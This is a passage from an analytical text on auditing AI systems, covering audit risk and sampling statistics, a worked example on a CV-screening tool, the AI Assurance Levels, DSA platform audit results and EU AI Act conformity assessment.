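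audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and cautiously sets inherent risk at 1. If the company has no reliable controls, control risk is also 1, so detection risk can be no more than 5%, and excluding a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tests with no failures. If the company's controls catch half of all material errors, control risk is 0.5 and detection risk can rise to 10%. The auditor then needs 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.10, which takes 230 tests with no failures.

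The formula is a planning aid, and the PCAOB says it does not include every factor that matters. The 5% is not the chance that a tool that passes is faulty. Suppose half of all tools are faulty and fail 1% of the time, and the other half never fail. Out of 1,000 tools, about 50 faulty ones and all 500 good ones would pass all 230 tests, so about 9% of the tools that pass would be faulty.

Justifying the 0.5 is the hard part. The PCAOB requires auditors to test any controls they rely on to set control risk below the maximum. A bookkeeper's signature on each invoice is easy to test, because the auditor can pull 60 invoices and check for it. An AI developer's controls might include a separate team that tests each release, filters on the model's outputs and staff who investigate complaints. An auditor can confirm that these exist and that people use them, but a control can operate as designed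 and still miss most faults.

An auditor could measure control risk by planting faults in a test version of the system and counting how many the developer's staff find without knowing where to look. If 20 faults are planted, the staff would need to find at least 15 to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least half. The developer's history is weaker evidence. A record of 40 faults caught before release and 10 discovered afterwards suggests a catch rate of 80%, but nobody knows how many faults are still undiscovered.

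The auditor's 10% miss rate must also hold for the faults that got past the developer's controls, which are likely to be the hardest to find. Suppose the auditor's tests miss 10% of all faults, and the developer's controls missed all of those too, perhaps because both used the same public benchmark. The audit risk is then 10%, twice the target. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the same problem for two AI agents built on one model.

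For automated tests, an assumption of 0.5 is seldom worth defending, since 69 more CVs are easy to test. Reducing the number of tests matters more when each one takes an expert a day of attacking the system, but the developer's controls are also hardest to measure in those cases. I would be even more wary of combining several generous assumptions, because a frontier developer could use them to argue that nobody needs to test its model. In an example in the PCAOB's sampling standard, controls catch 90% of errors and other tests catch 70% of the rest. Audit risk is then 3% before any detailed testing, so detailed testing may be unnecessary.

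The European Commission's rules for platform audits include the concepts of inherent, control and detection risk. The rules cover tests of algorithms and require reasonable assurance. Their definitions tell auditors to consider all three risks but don't prescribe a formula. That seems wise, because so little is known about control risk at AI companies.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Many audits of hiring tools concern a comparison between groups instead of a count of failures. In the earlier example of a tool that selects 50 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the impact ratio is 0.80. With so few people, chance could easily have moved it. A standard way to estimate by how much is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

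√(1/40 − 1/200 + 1/50 − 1/200) ≈ 0.187

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 1.15. The data are compatible with a tool that selects women at little more than half the men's rate, and with one that slightly favours women. With 2,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 0.71 to 0.90, which still includes ratios above and below the four-fifths threshold.

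The interval matters only if the claim is about how the tool tends to behave. If the claim is that last year's ratio was 0.80, and the auditor has counted every applicant, there is no sampling error to allow for.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor can presume that the tool complies and look for proof that it doesn't, or presume that it doesn't comply and require proof that it does. Each presumption puts the burden of proof on a different party. The table applies both to a tool that selects 25% of men, with a pass mark of 0.80 and a 5% risk of wrongly abandoning the presumption:

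| Impact ratio found | People in each group | Verdict if the auditor presumes compliance | Verdict if the auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 200 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.90 | 200 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.70 | 2,000 | Fail | Fail |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | Pass | Pass |

With 200 people in each group, the verdict depends on the presumption, whatever the ratio is, and only the larger samples provide enough evidence to settle it.

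The presumption also affects how much evidence a company wants to provide. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer with a bad record gains by handing over as little data as possible. The paper criticises New York City's Local Law 144 because, as the paper reads it, the law asks for a "statistically significant" bias audit without saying what the auditor should presume. A test can yield significant evidence against a presumption but can never confirm one, so an auditor who presumes compliance could collect data on a fair tool for years without reaching a significant result.

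When a company wants to advertise an audit or rely on it in public, it seems right for the auditor to presume non-compliance, because the company holds most of the evidence and a false pass harms applicants. Under the zero-failure rule, for example, the auditor assumes a failure rate of at least 1% until 299 tests without a failure rule it out. But a regulator that wants to fine an employer should normally have to prove the violation.

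Presuming non-compliance puts small employers at a disadvantage. Even if a tool selects exactly 25% of both men and women, the employer needs about 330 applicants of each sex to prove that the ratio of the two selection rates is above 0.80. Auditors can report that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, which the two-way test doesn't allow, and this is the accurate finding for an employer with 40 applicants.

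Repeated tests also make at least one wrong result more likely. An auditor who presumes compliance and checks 20 independent criteria, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the tool meets them all. If auditors instead presume non-compliance and accept a 5% risk of passing a tool that falls just short, a vendor who commissions ten independent audits of such a tool has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. A reader who sees one favourable report should therefore ask how many audits the vendor commissioned.

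### The AI Assurance Levels

Statistical confidence is of little use if the company gave the auditor the wrong system to test. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. The levels depend largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The dates in the table are forecasts made in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

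| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor may still miss | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Problems elsewhere in the company, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
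| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | That no one has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Evasion by those means | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mainly queries the system and reads a few internal documents. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor may examine anything in the company and monitors it for years. AAL-4 adds measures from arms control, such as unannounced inspections and tests for tampered chips. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced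 developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 will depend on heavy investment starting soon.

Readers need to know both the assurance level of an audit and its sample size. An auditor at AAL-1 could run 2,995 tests without a failure and exclude a failure rate of 0.1%, but only for whatever system the company had connected to the test account. At AAL-4, an auditor could be almost certain which system was running and still know little about its failure rate after 30 tests.

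The levels also mostly measure effort and access. An incompetent team with full access for three years would meet much of AAL-3's description. Nobody has yet shown how much more often auditors reach the right answer at one level than at the level below.

The levels correspond poorly to limited and reasonable assurance, although their names suggest a match. AAL-1 is the level closest to limited assurance, and its sample conclusion, that the auditor "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", is worded negatively, as limited-assurance conclusions are. But the accountants' rules require scepticism and meaningful evidence even for limited assurance, while an AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

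AAL-3 is the nearest equivalent to reasonable assurance in a financial audit, although it covers far more of the company than most assurance engagements do. AAL-2 resembles reasonable assurance in that it supports positive statements, such as that the company followed its own rule for approving a release. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, while the PCAOB requires reasonable assurance in a financial audit to cover fraud as well as honest error. AAL-4 has no counterpart in accounting.

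The accountants' levels describe how sure the auditor is about a particular claim, whether it is broad or narrow. An AAL also reflects the length of the audit, the depth of access and the share of the company examined. An auditor with complete records could give reasonable assurance on one year's selection rates within weeks, but such a short, narrow audit would rank near the bottom of the AAL scale. A report on a frontier developer should therefore state the level of assurance for each claim separately from the audit's AAL.

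The employer's board doesn't need an AAL, but it can ask for different levels of assurance on different claims, which the IAASB allows within one report. Reasonable assurance is realistic for the selection rates, because the employer holds records for all 10,000 applicants. The board may have to settle for limited assurance on the penalty for career breaks, because the auditor depends on test accounts that the vendor controls.

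## Reporting a conclusion and saying how long it holds

If the board asks for reasonable assurance on selection rates and limited assurance on career breaks, the report has to make clear which level applies to which claim. Otherwise readers may take the weaker finding to be as solid as the stronger one. Under ISAE 3000, the report also identifies the subject matter, the criteria and the responsible party. It summarises the auditor's work, describes any significant limits on it, and states a conclusion in one of four forms:

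| Form | When the auditor uses it |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence supports the claim in all material respects |
| Qualified | A material problem or gap in the evidence affects only part of the subject matter, so the auditor accepts the claim "except for" that part |
| Adverse | The problem is material and so widespread that a mere exception would mislead readers |
| Disclaimer | Missing evidence could hide a material and widespread problem, so the auditor refuses to conclude |

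After an adverse conclusion, the board knows that the employer failed the criterion. After a disclaimer, it knows only that the auditor couldn't tell.

The form of the opinion also depends on how the claim is worded. If the employer reports that women's selection rate was 0.70 times men's, and the auditor finds this correct, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion on that figure. If the employer claims to have met a minimum of 0.80, the same records lead to an adverse opinion.

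### A specimen for the CV-screening tool

A short report to the board might read as follows (the test results are invented):

> We examined how the employer shortlisted all 10,000 people who applied between 1 October 2025 and 30 September 2026, and how releases 4.1 and 4.2 of the vendor's application scored CVs with the employer's settings. The recruitment department is responsible for the shortlisting. The employer paid for this audit. The vendor could correct factual errors but could not change our conclusions. We give reasonable assurance on selection rates and limited assurance on career breaks and foreign qualifications. For selection rates, the criterion was that the share of women whom recruiters contacted should be at least 80% of the share of men. We checked the employer's records against a random sample of emails and call records. Recruiters contacted 30% of men and 21% of women,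 a ratio of 0.70, so in our opinion the employer did not meet the criterion. To test career breaks, we added a two-year break to copies of 200 CVs for each type of job. The criterion allowed the average score to fall by up to two points out of 100, and nothing came to our attention to suggest that release 4.2 exceeded this limit. To test foreign qualifications, we replaced domestic qualifications with equivalent foreign ones and applied the same limit. Scores for nursing CVs fell by six points on average. Except for nursing, nothing came to our attention to suggest that release 4.2 exceeded the limit. The vendor has withdrawn release 4.1, so we express no conclusion on how it treated career breaks or foreign qualifications. We did not examine ethnicity, age, disability or whether the application finds the best candidates. Our conclusions on release 4.2 lapse if the vendor changes the application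 or its language model, or if the employer changes the scoring instructions or screens for other types of job.

This report contains all four forms of conclusion, and a single overall grade would leave out most of what the board needs. The adverse conclusion doesn't show that the tool caused the gap between men and women, because recruiters also chose whom to contact. The board can act on the qualified conclusion at once by stopping its use of the scores for nurses.

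### A report template and its early testing

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a prototype for third-party assurance of AI systems (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026). They use "audit" for a check of results after deployment and "assurance" for a broader, more constructive review that also covers how a team built the system. Accountants instead treat an audit as one kind of assurance.

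The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and models. The assessor then rates each stage of the system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for the process and its outcome. The final report recommends improvements and gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor had inadequate access.
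2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The grade for inadequate access is a good idea because it stops a refusal to share evidence from looking like a pass. But the template has no equivalent of an accountant's qualified ("except for") opinion, so an overall grade could not report one result for nurses and another for other applicants. The baseline comes from earlier research and the team's own experience, and an accountant would not presume that criteria from those sources are suitable.

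Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already stopped using it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, but nobody from the communities the housing system would affect. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views.

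The team reports early evidence that the method is sound, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. It also learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters. The evidence is weak, which the team largely accepts by calling it exploratory. The researchers applied their own method, and they used the first system to help write the rating scale, then rated that system with it. Nobody has yet tested whether two independent assessors would give the same grade, or whether a system improves after an assessment.

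### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The best evidence on how such reports work comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires the companies that run these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

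The auditor must not sell the company related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit. A firm may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The company still chooses its auditor, which was part of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The report must describe the auditor's methods, declare the auditor's interests and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why. If the opinion is not "positive", the report also includes recommendations and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an implementation report, in which it may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and sets out any alternative measures. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the deadline for publishing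 the audit report is three months after the audit ends.

Delegated Regulation 2024/436, the European Commission's detailed rules for these audits, requires reasonable assurance on every obligation. Companies must give auditors access to data, staff, premises and test environments. For algorithmic systems, the rules call for tests as well as document reviews, and auditors must justify their sample sizes.

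The rules are weaker on criteria, which auditors are supposed to base on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its compliance. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the final version dropped any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria for management's. An auditor who doubts a company's benchmarks but finds that it meets them should grade the result "positive with comments", which is still a pass. If the same rule applied to the CV vendor, and the vendor had set its limit for the career-break penalty at ten points, a nine-point penalty could pass with a comment.

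"Positive with comments" is not the same as a qualified opinion, because the comments may not concern compliance itself. At least one auditor has expressed partial compliance anyway, using the label "negative – except for" in the audit report on Google Play that Google (2025) published.

### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

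| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual obligations graded positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations graded positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations graded negative | 11% | 6% |

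The overall opinions carry little information, because most services get a negative one even though they pass on most obligations. Auditors are also inconsistent in how they reach these opinions. X received no negative grade on any single obligation in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

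The percentages for individual obligations also need to be read with care. Each column adds up to 100%, so the percentages appear to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative grade in 2024 but had the highest share of negative grades in 2025. This may be partly because its auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each grade once for every obligation in the article.

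Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, as Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* For the DSA's central duties, which are to assess and reduce risks to society, the firms mostly made procedural checks. They checked whether a company had a documented process and whether it had linked each risk to a countermeasure.

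For example, a company must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In at least three audits, the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. The auditor could not say that a particular feature should have had an assessment, because nobody had set a threshold for "critical impact".

KPMG's figures for 2025 fit this account. Auditors gave an unreserved "positive" to 87% of services on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, but to only 32% on the duty to carry out the assessment and 30% on the duty to reduce the risks. Negative grades on the recommender systems that choose what users see fell to zero. But the duties behind those grades mainly concern explaining the systems and offering an option without profiling, which a platform can do even if its algorithm promotes harmful videos.

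Auditors and critics largely agree on these facts but draw different lessons from them. Brown, on the auditors' side, blames the lack of criteria, which left each audit firm to derive its own from the law. Albert thinks auditors also chose caution, and that even a critical audit can turn a social problem into a checklist of documents. Both are probably right, but better criteria alone would not have prevented what happened at X.

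### Refusing to conclude when a regulator is investigating

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on the risk duties. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems affected the risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired BDO for the second round.

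BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold relevant evidence the auditor hasn't seen. BDO followed this advice. In the first round, four services received disclaimers on the risk duties for the same reason.

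The group's argument has some merit, since missing evidence is a proper ground for a disclaimer. But an auditor almost never sees everything a regulator might hold, and DSA auditors have extensive rights to the company's own records. If those records already show a failure, the regulator's files are unlikely to change that finding. Albert suspects that auditors mainly fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. When auditors disclaim, readers lose an independent opinion on the matters that worry the regulator most.

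A company can change auditors in good faith, and some audit laws require a change after a number of years. A sensible safeguard would be to require the company to publish its reasons for the change and the new auditor to respond to the old one's unresolved findings.

### The third round and the first AI service

The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that not all of them were out by 1 December. FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

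This round also suggests that outside criteria help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now measure themselves against those guidelines. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that they aren't binding, but that platforms could adopt them as benchmarks on a comply-or-explain basis, which auditors could then challenge.

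The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, so ChatGPT's should begin around December 2026, with a report due within a year. Its auditor will have to judge a service whose underlying model may change several times in that period.

### Why an AI audit expires

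A finding about the past, such as that recruiters contacted women at 0.70 times the rate for men last year, stays true even if the software is later updated. But the conclusion that release 4.2 treats career breaks acceptably is useful only while the tool and the setting it is used in stay much the same.

They can change even if the vendor leaves the tool alone. The employer might start using it to hire drivers, or applicants might begin to write their CVs with language models. Recruiters who once read every CV might learn to trust the scores and read only the top ten.

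Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lose its status automatically when one of them fails. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes fast. For the CV-screening tool, the triggers might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
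| The vendor edits the scoring instructions or fixes a minor fault | Rescore a fixed set of CVs and repeat the full tests only if scores move |
| The vendor issues a new release or the developer replaces the model | Repeat the tests for career breaks and foreign qualifications before recruiters use the scores |
| The employer screens for a new type of job | Test CVs for that job |
| The mix of applicants or the style of their CVs changes noticeably | Draw a new sample of CVs and repeat the tests |
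| Recruiters change how they use the scores | Recalculate selection rates after three months |
| An applicant makes a credible complaint of discrimination | Investigate that complaint and similar cases |

Even if a conclusion expires automatically, somebody has to notice the event that ends it and tell the report's readers. The employer's contract could require the vendor to announce changes in advance, and the published report could have a web page that shows which conclusions still hold.

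If every small change cancels a favourable conclusion and requires a re-audit, the vendor has a reason to delay repairs. A lighter test for minor changes reduces this problem, but the vendor shouldn't decide which changes are minor.

### What continuous monitoring can and can't catch

Suppose the employer rescores the same 50 CVs every week, and chance alone moves their average score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An alarm that goes off when the average moves by more than 0.98 points has a 5% chance of going off falsely each week. Over 52 independent weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. If every alarm brings in the auditor, the employer will soon be tempted to ignore the alarms.

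Raising the threshold to 1.65 points cuts the weekly risk to 0.1% and the yearly risk to about 5%. But if a model update then lowers the average by 1.5 points, the stricter alarm has only a 38% chance of catching it in a given week, compared with 85% for the looser one, and needs four weeks to reach about the same 85%. With 10,000 applicants a year, roughly 770 people would apply in that time. That delay matters, but a yearly audit could miss the change for far longer.

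Weekly checks of old CVs would not reveal that the applicants had changed, so the employer also has to monitor who applies. The checks would reveal a penalty that hurts one group and helps another by the same amount only if the employer tracks the groups separately.

The auditor should probably not run this monitoring for the employer. The employer would come to rely on it as one of its own controls, and the auditor would later have to judge its own work. The Commission's rules for platform audits similarly treat even one-off tests for a company's internal compliance checks as non-audit services. The auditor can instead check that the monitoring works, for instance by secretly altering some of the scores to see whether the alarm goes off.

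The DSA deals with the expiry of audit conclusions mainly through its audit schedule. Each audit period has to start where the last one ended, so every month is examined, but the conclusions are dated by the time readers see them. The second audit of Google Play covered June 2024 to May 2025, and the reports from that round came out about six months after the period ended.

### The expectation gap

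Even a current and accurate report can mislead people who expect too much of it. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver the "audit expectation gap". In *The audit expectation gap*, a review of the research, Quick (2020) divides the gap into unreasonable expectations, reasonable expectations that no rule requires auditors to meet, and failures by auditors to meet existing rules.

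In a 1993 study in New Zealand, Porter attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to inadequate rules and 16% to what the public perceived as poor performance. No audit can provide absolute assurance that accounts are free of material errors or fraud, but in a 1994 survey of American investors, 47% wanted it for errors and 71% wanted it for fraud.

These studies concern financial accounts, and the proportions for AI may be quite different, but the CV-screening case can show all three parts. A board member who thinks "audited" means the tool can never discriminate expects the impossible. One who wants to know whether the tool finds good candidates is being reasonable, but no suitable criterion exists yet. If the auditor never checked which release was running, the auditor did poor work.

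Platform audits have the same problem. Scott and Jahangir point out that the DSA reports don't cover whether companies are keeping users safe, though most people would probably take a "positive" opinion to mean that they are.

Longer reports only partly prevent misunderstanding. Several studies in Quick's review found that a fuller report corrected readers' views on the matters it covered. In a British experiment with MBA students, however, a fuller report also raised expectations about matters it left out. An auditor should therefore warn readers against the wrong conclusion they are most likely to draw, as in the specimen's statement that nobody examined whether the tool finds the best candidates.

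### Audit washing

The expectation gap can arise even when everyone is honest. Audit washing, in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system, often exploits that gap. The vendor could use the specimen to advertise that "independent auditors found no sign of a penalty for career breaks". The vendor could defend each word, but a buyer would not learn about the nurses or the employer's adverse result.

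A weak criterion can have the same effect without selective quotation, as the forensic laboratories' use of ASB 018 shows. Selective publication can too, and New York's hiring law makes it easy. The DSA is better in this respect because it requires platforms to publish negative opinions as well.

The employer can protect its own report with a contract in which the vendor agrees to quote the conclusions only in full, with the date and release number, and to stop quoting them once they lapse. The auditor should keep the right to publicly correct a misleading advertisement, because buyers who see the advertisement may never read the report.

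## What the EU AI Act requires, and who checks it

The employer's board commissioned its audit voluntarily, so it could choose the auditor, the scope and the pass mark. If the employer recruits in the EU, the tool will also have to comply with the AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, human oversight and data quality. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses. Even so, nobody outside the vendor's company has to examine the tool before employers start using it.

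Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider", because it sells the tool under its own name, and the employer is the "deployer". The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems like this one were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

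Many tools will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the vendor launches release 5.0 in November 2027 and then makes only small changes, employers could still be using it in 2030 without any assessment under the Act. How many tools stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

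### Who assesses which system

Article 43 sets out two procedures for showing that a stand-alone high-risk system meets the requirements. Both appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

Under "internal control", described in Annex VI, the provider assesses itself. It checks that its quality management system, meaning its written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI, complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans are consistent with that documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity "under the sole responsibility of the provider", adds the CE marking and registers the AI system in an EU database.

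Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then issues a certificate or gives its reasons for refusing one.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system without such standards or specifications | A notified body |
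| Biometric system for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, where Annex VII applies | The public authority that supervises the market, acting as the notified body |
| Other stand-alone high-risk systems, including CV screening, exam scoring and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in a product such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own safety law specifies |

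Internal control isn't an audit as accountants or ISO define one, because the responsible party is also the examiner. The CV vendor can't choose the stricter procedure. Article 43 assigns its system to internal control, and the amended Act lists codes for the systems that notified bodies may assess, with none for hiring tools. The vendor can still pay for a voluntary audit, but the result would have no special status under the Act.

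A CE marking can be based solely on the provider's own assessment, though buyers could easily take it to mean that an independent expert has checked the tool. Buyers can tell whether a notified body took part by looking for its identification number, which must follow the marking.

### What a notified body can demand

Annex VII gives the notified body access in stages. The body first receives the technical documentation, which includes the provider's test reports and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it also gets full access to the data the provider used to train, validate and test the system, remotely if necessary.

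The notified body may ask the provider for more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. This requirement is stricter than the approach of the criterion audit, whose designers prefer the company to do the testing.

A notified body can get access to the model itself, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. It also has to give reasons for its request and show that it needs the model to assess conformity. Trying other means first is sensible for most claims about accuracy, but it is less suitable for hidden tendencies, because an assessor may not know that those means have failed.

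A certificate for a stand-alone system lasts up to four years, and one for AI in a product up to five. A system can change many times in that period, so the provider has to report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a new assessment is necessary. The notified body also periodically audits the quality management system and may retest the AI system during these audits.

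A provider under internal control has no such supervisor. It must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that it didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But the CV vendor would itself decide whether a change is substantial, and it has an obvious reason to decide that the change is minor.

The provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, an arrangement with the same weakness as the one in Gujarat. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, supervises some systems directly, such as a biometric system that a model developer builds on its own model. For these systems, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays the notified body directly but apparently does not choose it.

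### How missing standards create work for outside assessors

A harmonised standard converts the Act's general requirements into technical ones. If a provider follows the standard, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. For biometric systems, such as software that identifies people in a crowd or infers their emotions, standards also determine who assesses the system.

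A company that sells face-recognition software to shopping centres may do its own assessment if harmonised standards cover all the requirements and it has applied them in full. It must go to a notified body if it has applied only part of a standard, or if no standards exist and the Commission hasn't issued specifications of its own. If the Commission has accepted a standard with a restriction, the notified body must assess the restricted part.

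A similar rule applies to products that contain high-risk AI. Some product safety laws let a manufacturer opt out of outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps that option, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Until these exist, the manufacturer can't opt out.

The standards are very late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 the EU had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión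 Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies the published standard as EN 18286:2026 and dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

That standard probably doesn't let biometric providers assess themselves. Article 43 refers to standards for the system requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, such as accuracy and human oversight, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't help a vendor either, since ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the Act.

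The rule is a sensible precaution, because a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own work when there are no agreed technical requirements. But it also requires outside assessment where assessors have the least to assess against. Unlike an accountant, who could decline such an engagement, a notified body has to reach a decision. Until there are standards, each notified body will have to decide for itself how accurate face recognition should be. A provider could then look for the most lenient one, although notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused.

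Once the standards arrive, the criteria will improve and biometric providers will be free to stop using outside assessors. The Commission could achieve the same result sooner by adopting its own "common specifications", which it may do if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely within a reasonable period. Nobody can yet tell how many outside assessments the lack of standards will lead to, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 and more standards may appear before then.

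The supply of assessors is also uncertain. To avoid a shortage for AI in products, the amended Act lets bodies already designated under the product laws assess AI as well, if they have shown that they meet certain requirements, including some on competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. Each application must use a set of codes to specify the kinds of system the body can assess. There are codes for remote biometric identification, image-processing systems, generative AI and AI agents, for example. This should help prevent a body that knows only medical hardware from certifying a language model, if the authorities check the claimed expertise properly.

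### Can an auditor test "appropriate" accuracy?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act does not specify which metrics to use or set a minimum level of accuracy.

The result can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them have the advertised qualifications. One tool shortlists 80 people, 40 of them qualified. It wrongly rejects 60 qualified people and accepts 40 unqualified ones, so it is right about the other 900 and its accuracy is 90%. A second tool that rejects everybody is wrong only about the 100 qualified applicants, so its accuracy is also 90%.

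Judged by the accountants' five characteristics of suitable criteria, "appropriate accuracy" is relevant to an employer but clearly not reliable, because two competent auditors could choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions. It also isn't neutral if the vendor picks the measure after seeing the results. It is therefore hard to presume, as the accountants' standard does, that the criterion is suitable because it comes from a law.

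An auditor could still check part of the requirement. The technical documentation must contain the system's accuracy for the groups it is intended for, as well as a justification of the measures. The auditor can test whether those figures are correct and whether the vendor left out a group, such as nurses who trained abroad. The outcome would resemble a New York bias audit, with a verified number and no pass mark. To go further, somebody has to write a criterion such as this one:

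> For each type of job the vendor sells the tool for, the tool shortlists at least 90% of the applicants who have all the advertised qualifications, and at least 85% of such applicants in each group named in the documentation.

The percentages are invented and open to dispute, but two auditors given the same CVs and the same definition of "qualified" could agree on whether the tool meets them.

### Can an auditor test effective human oversight?

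Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

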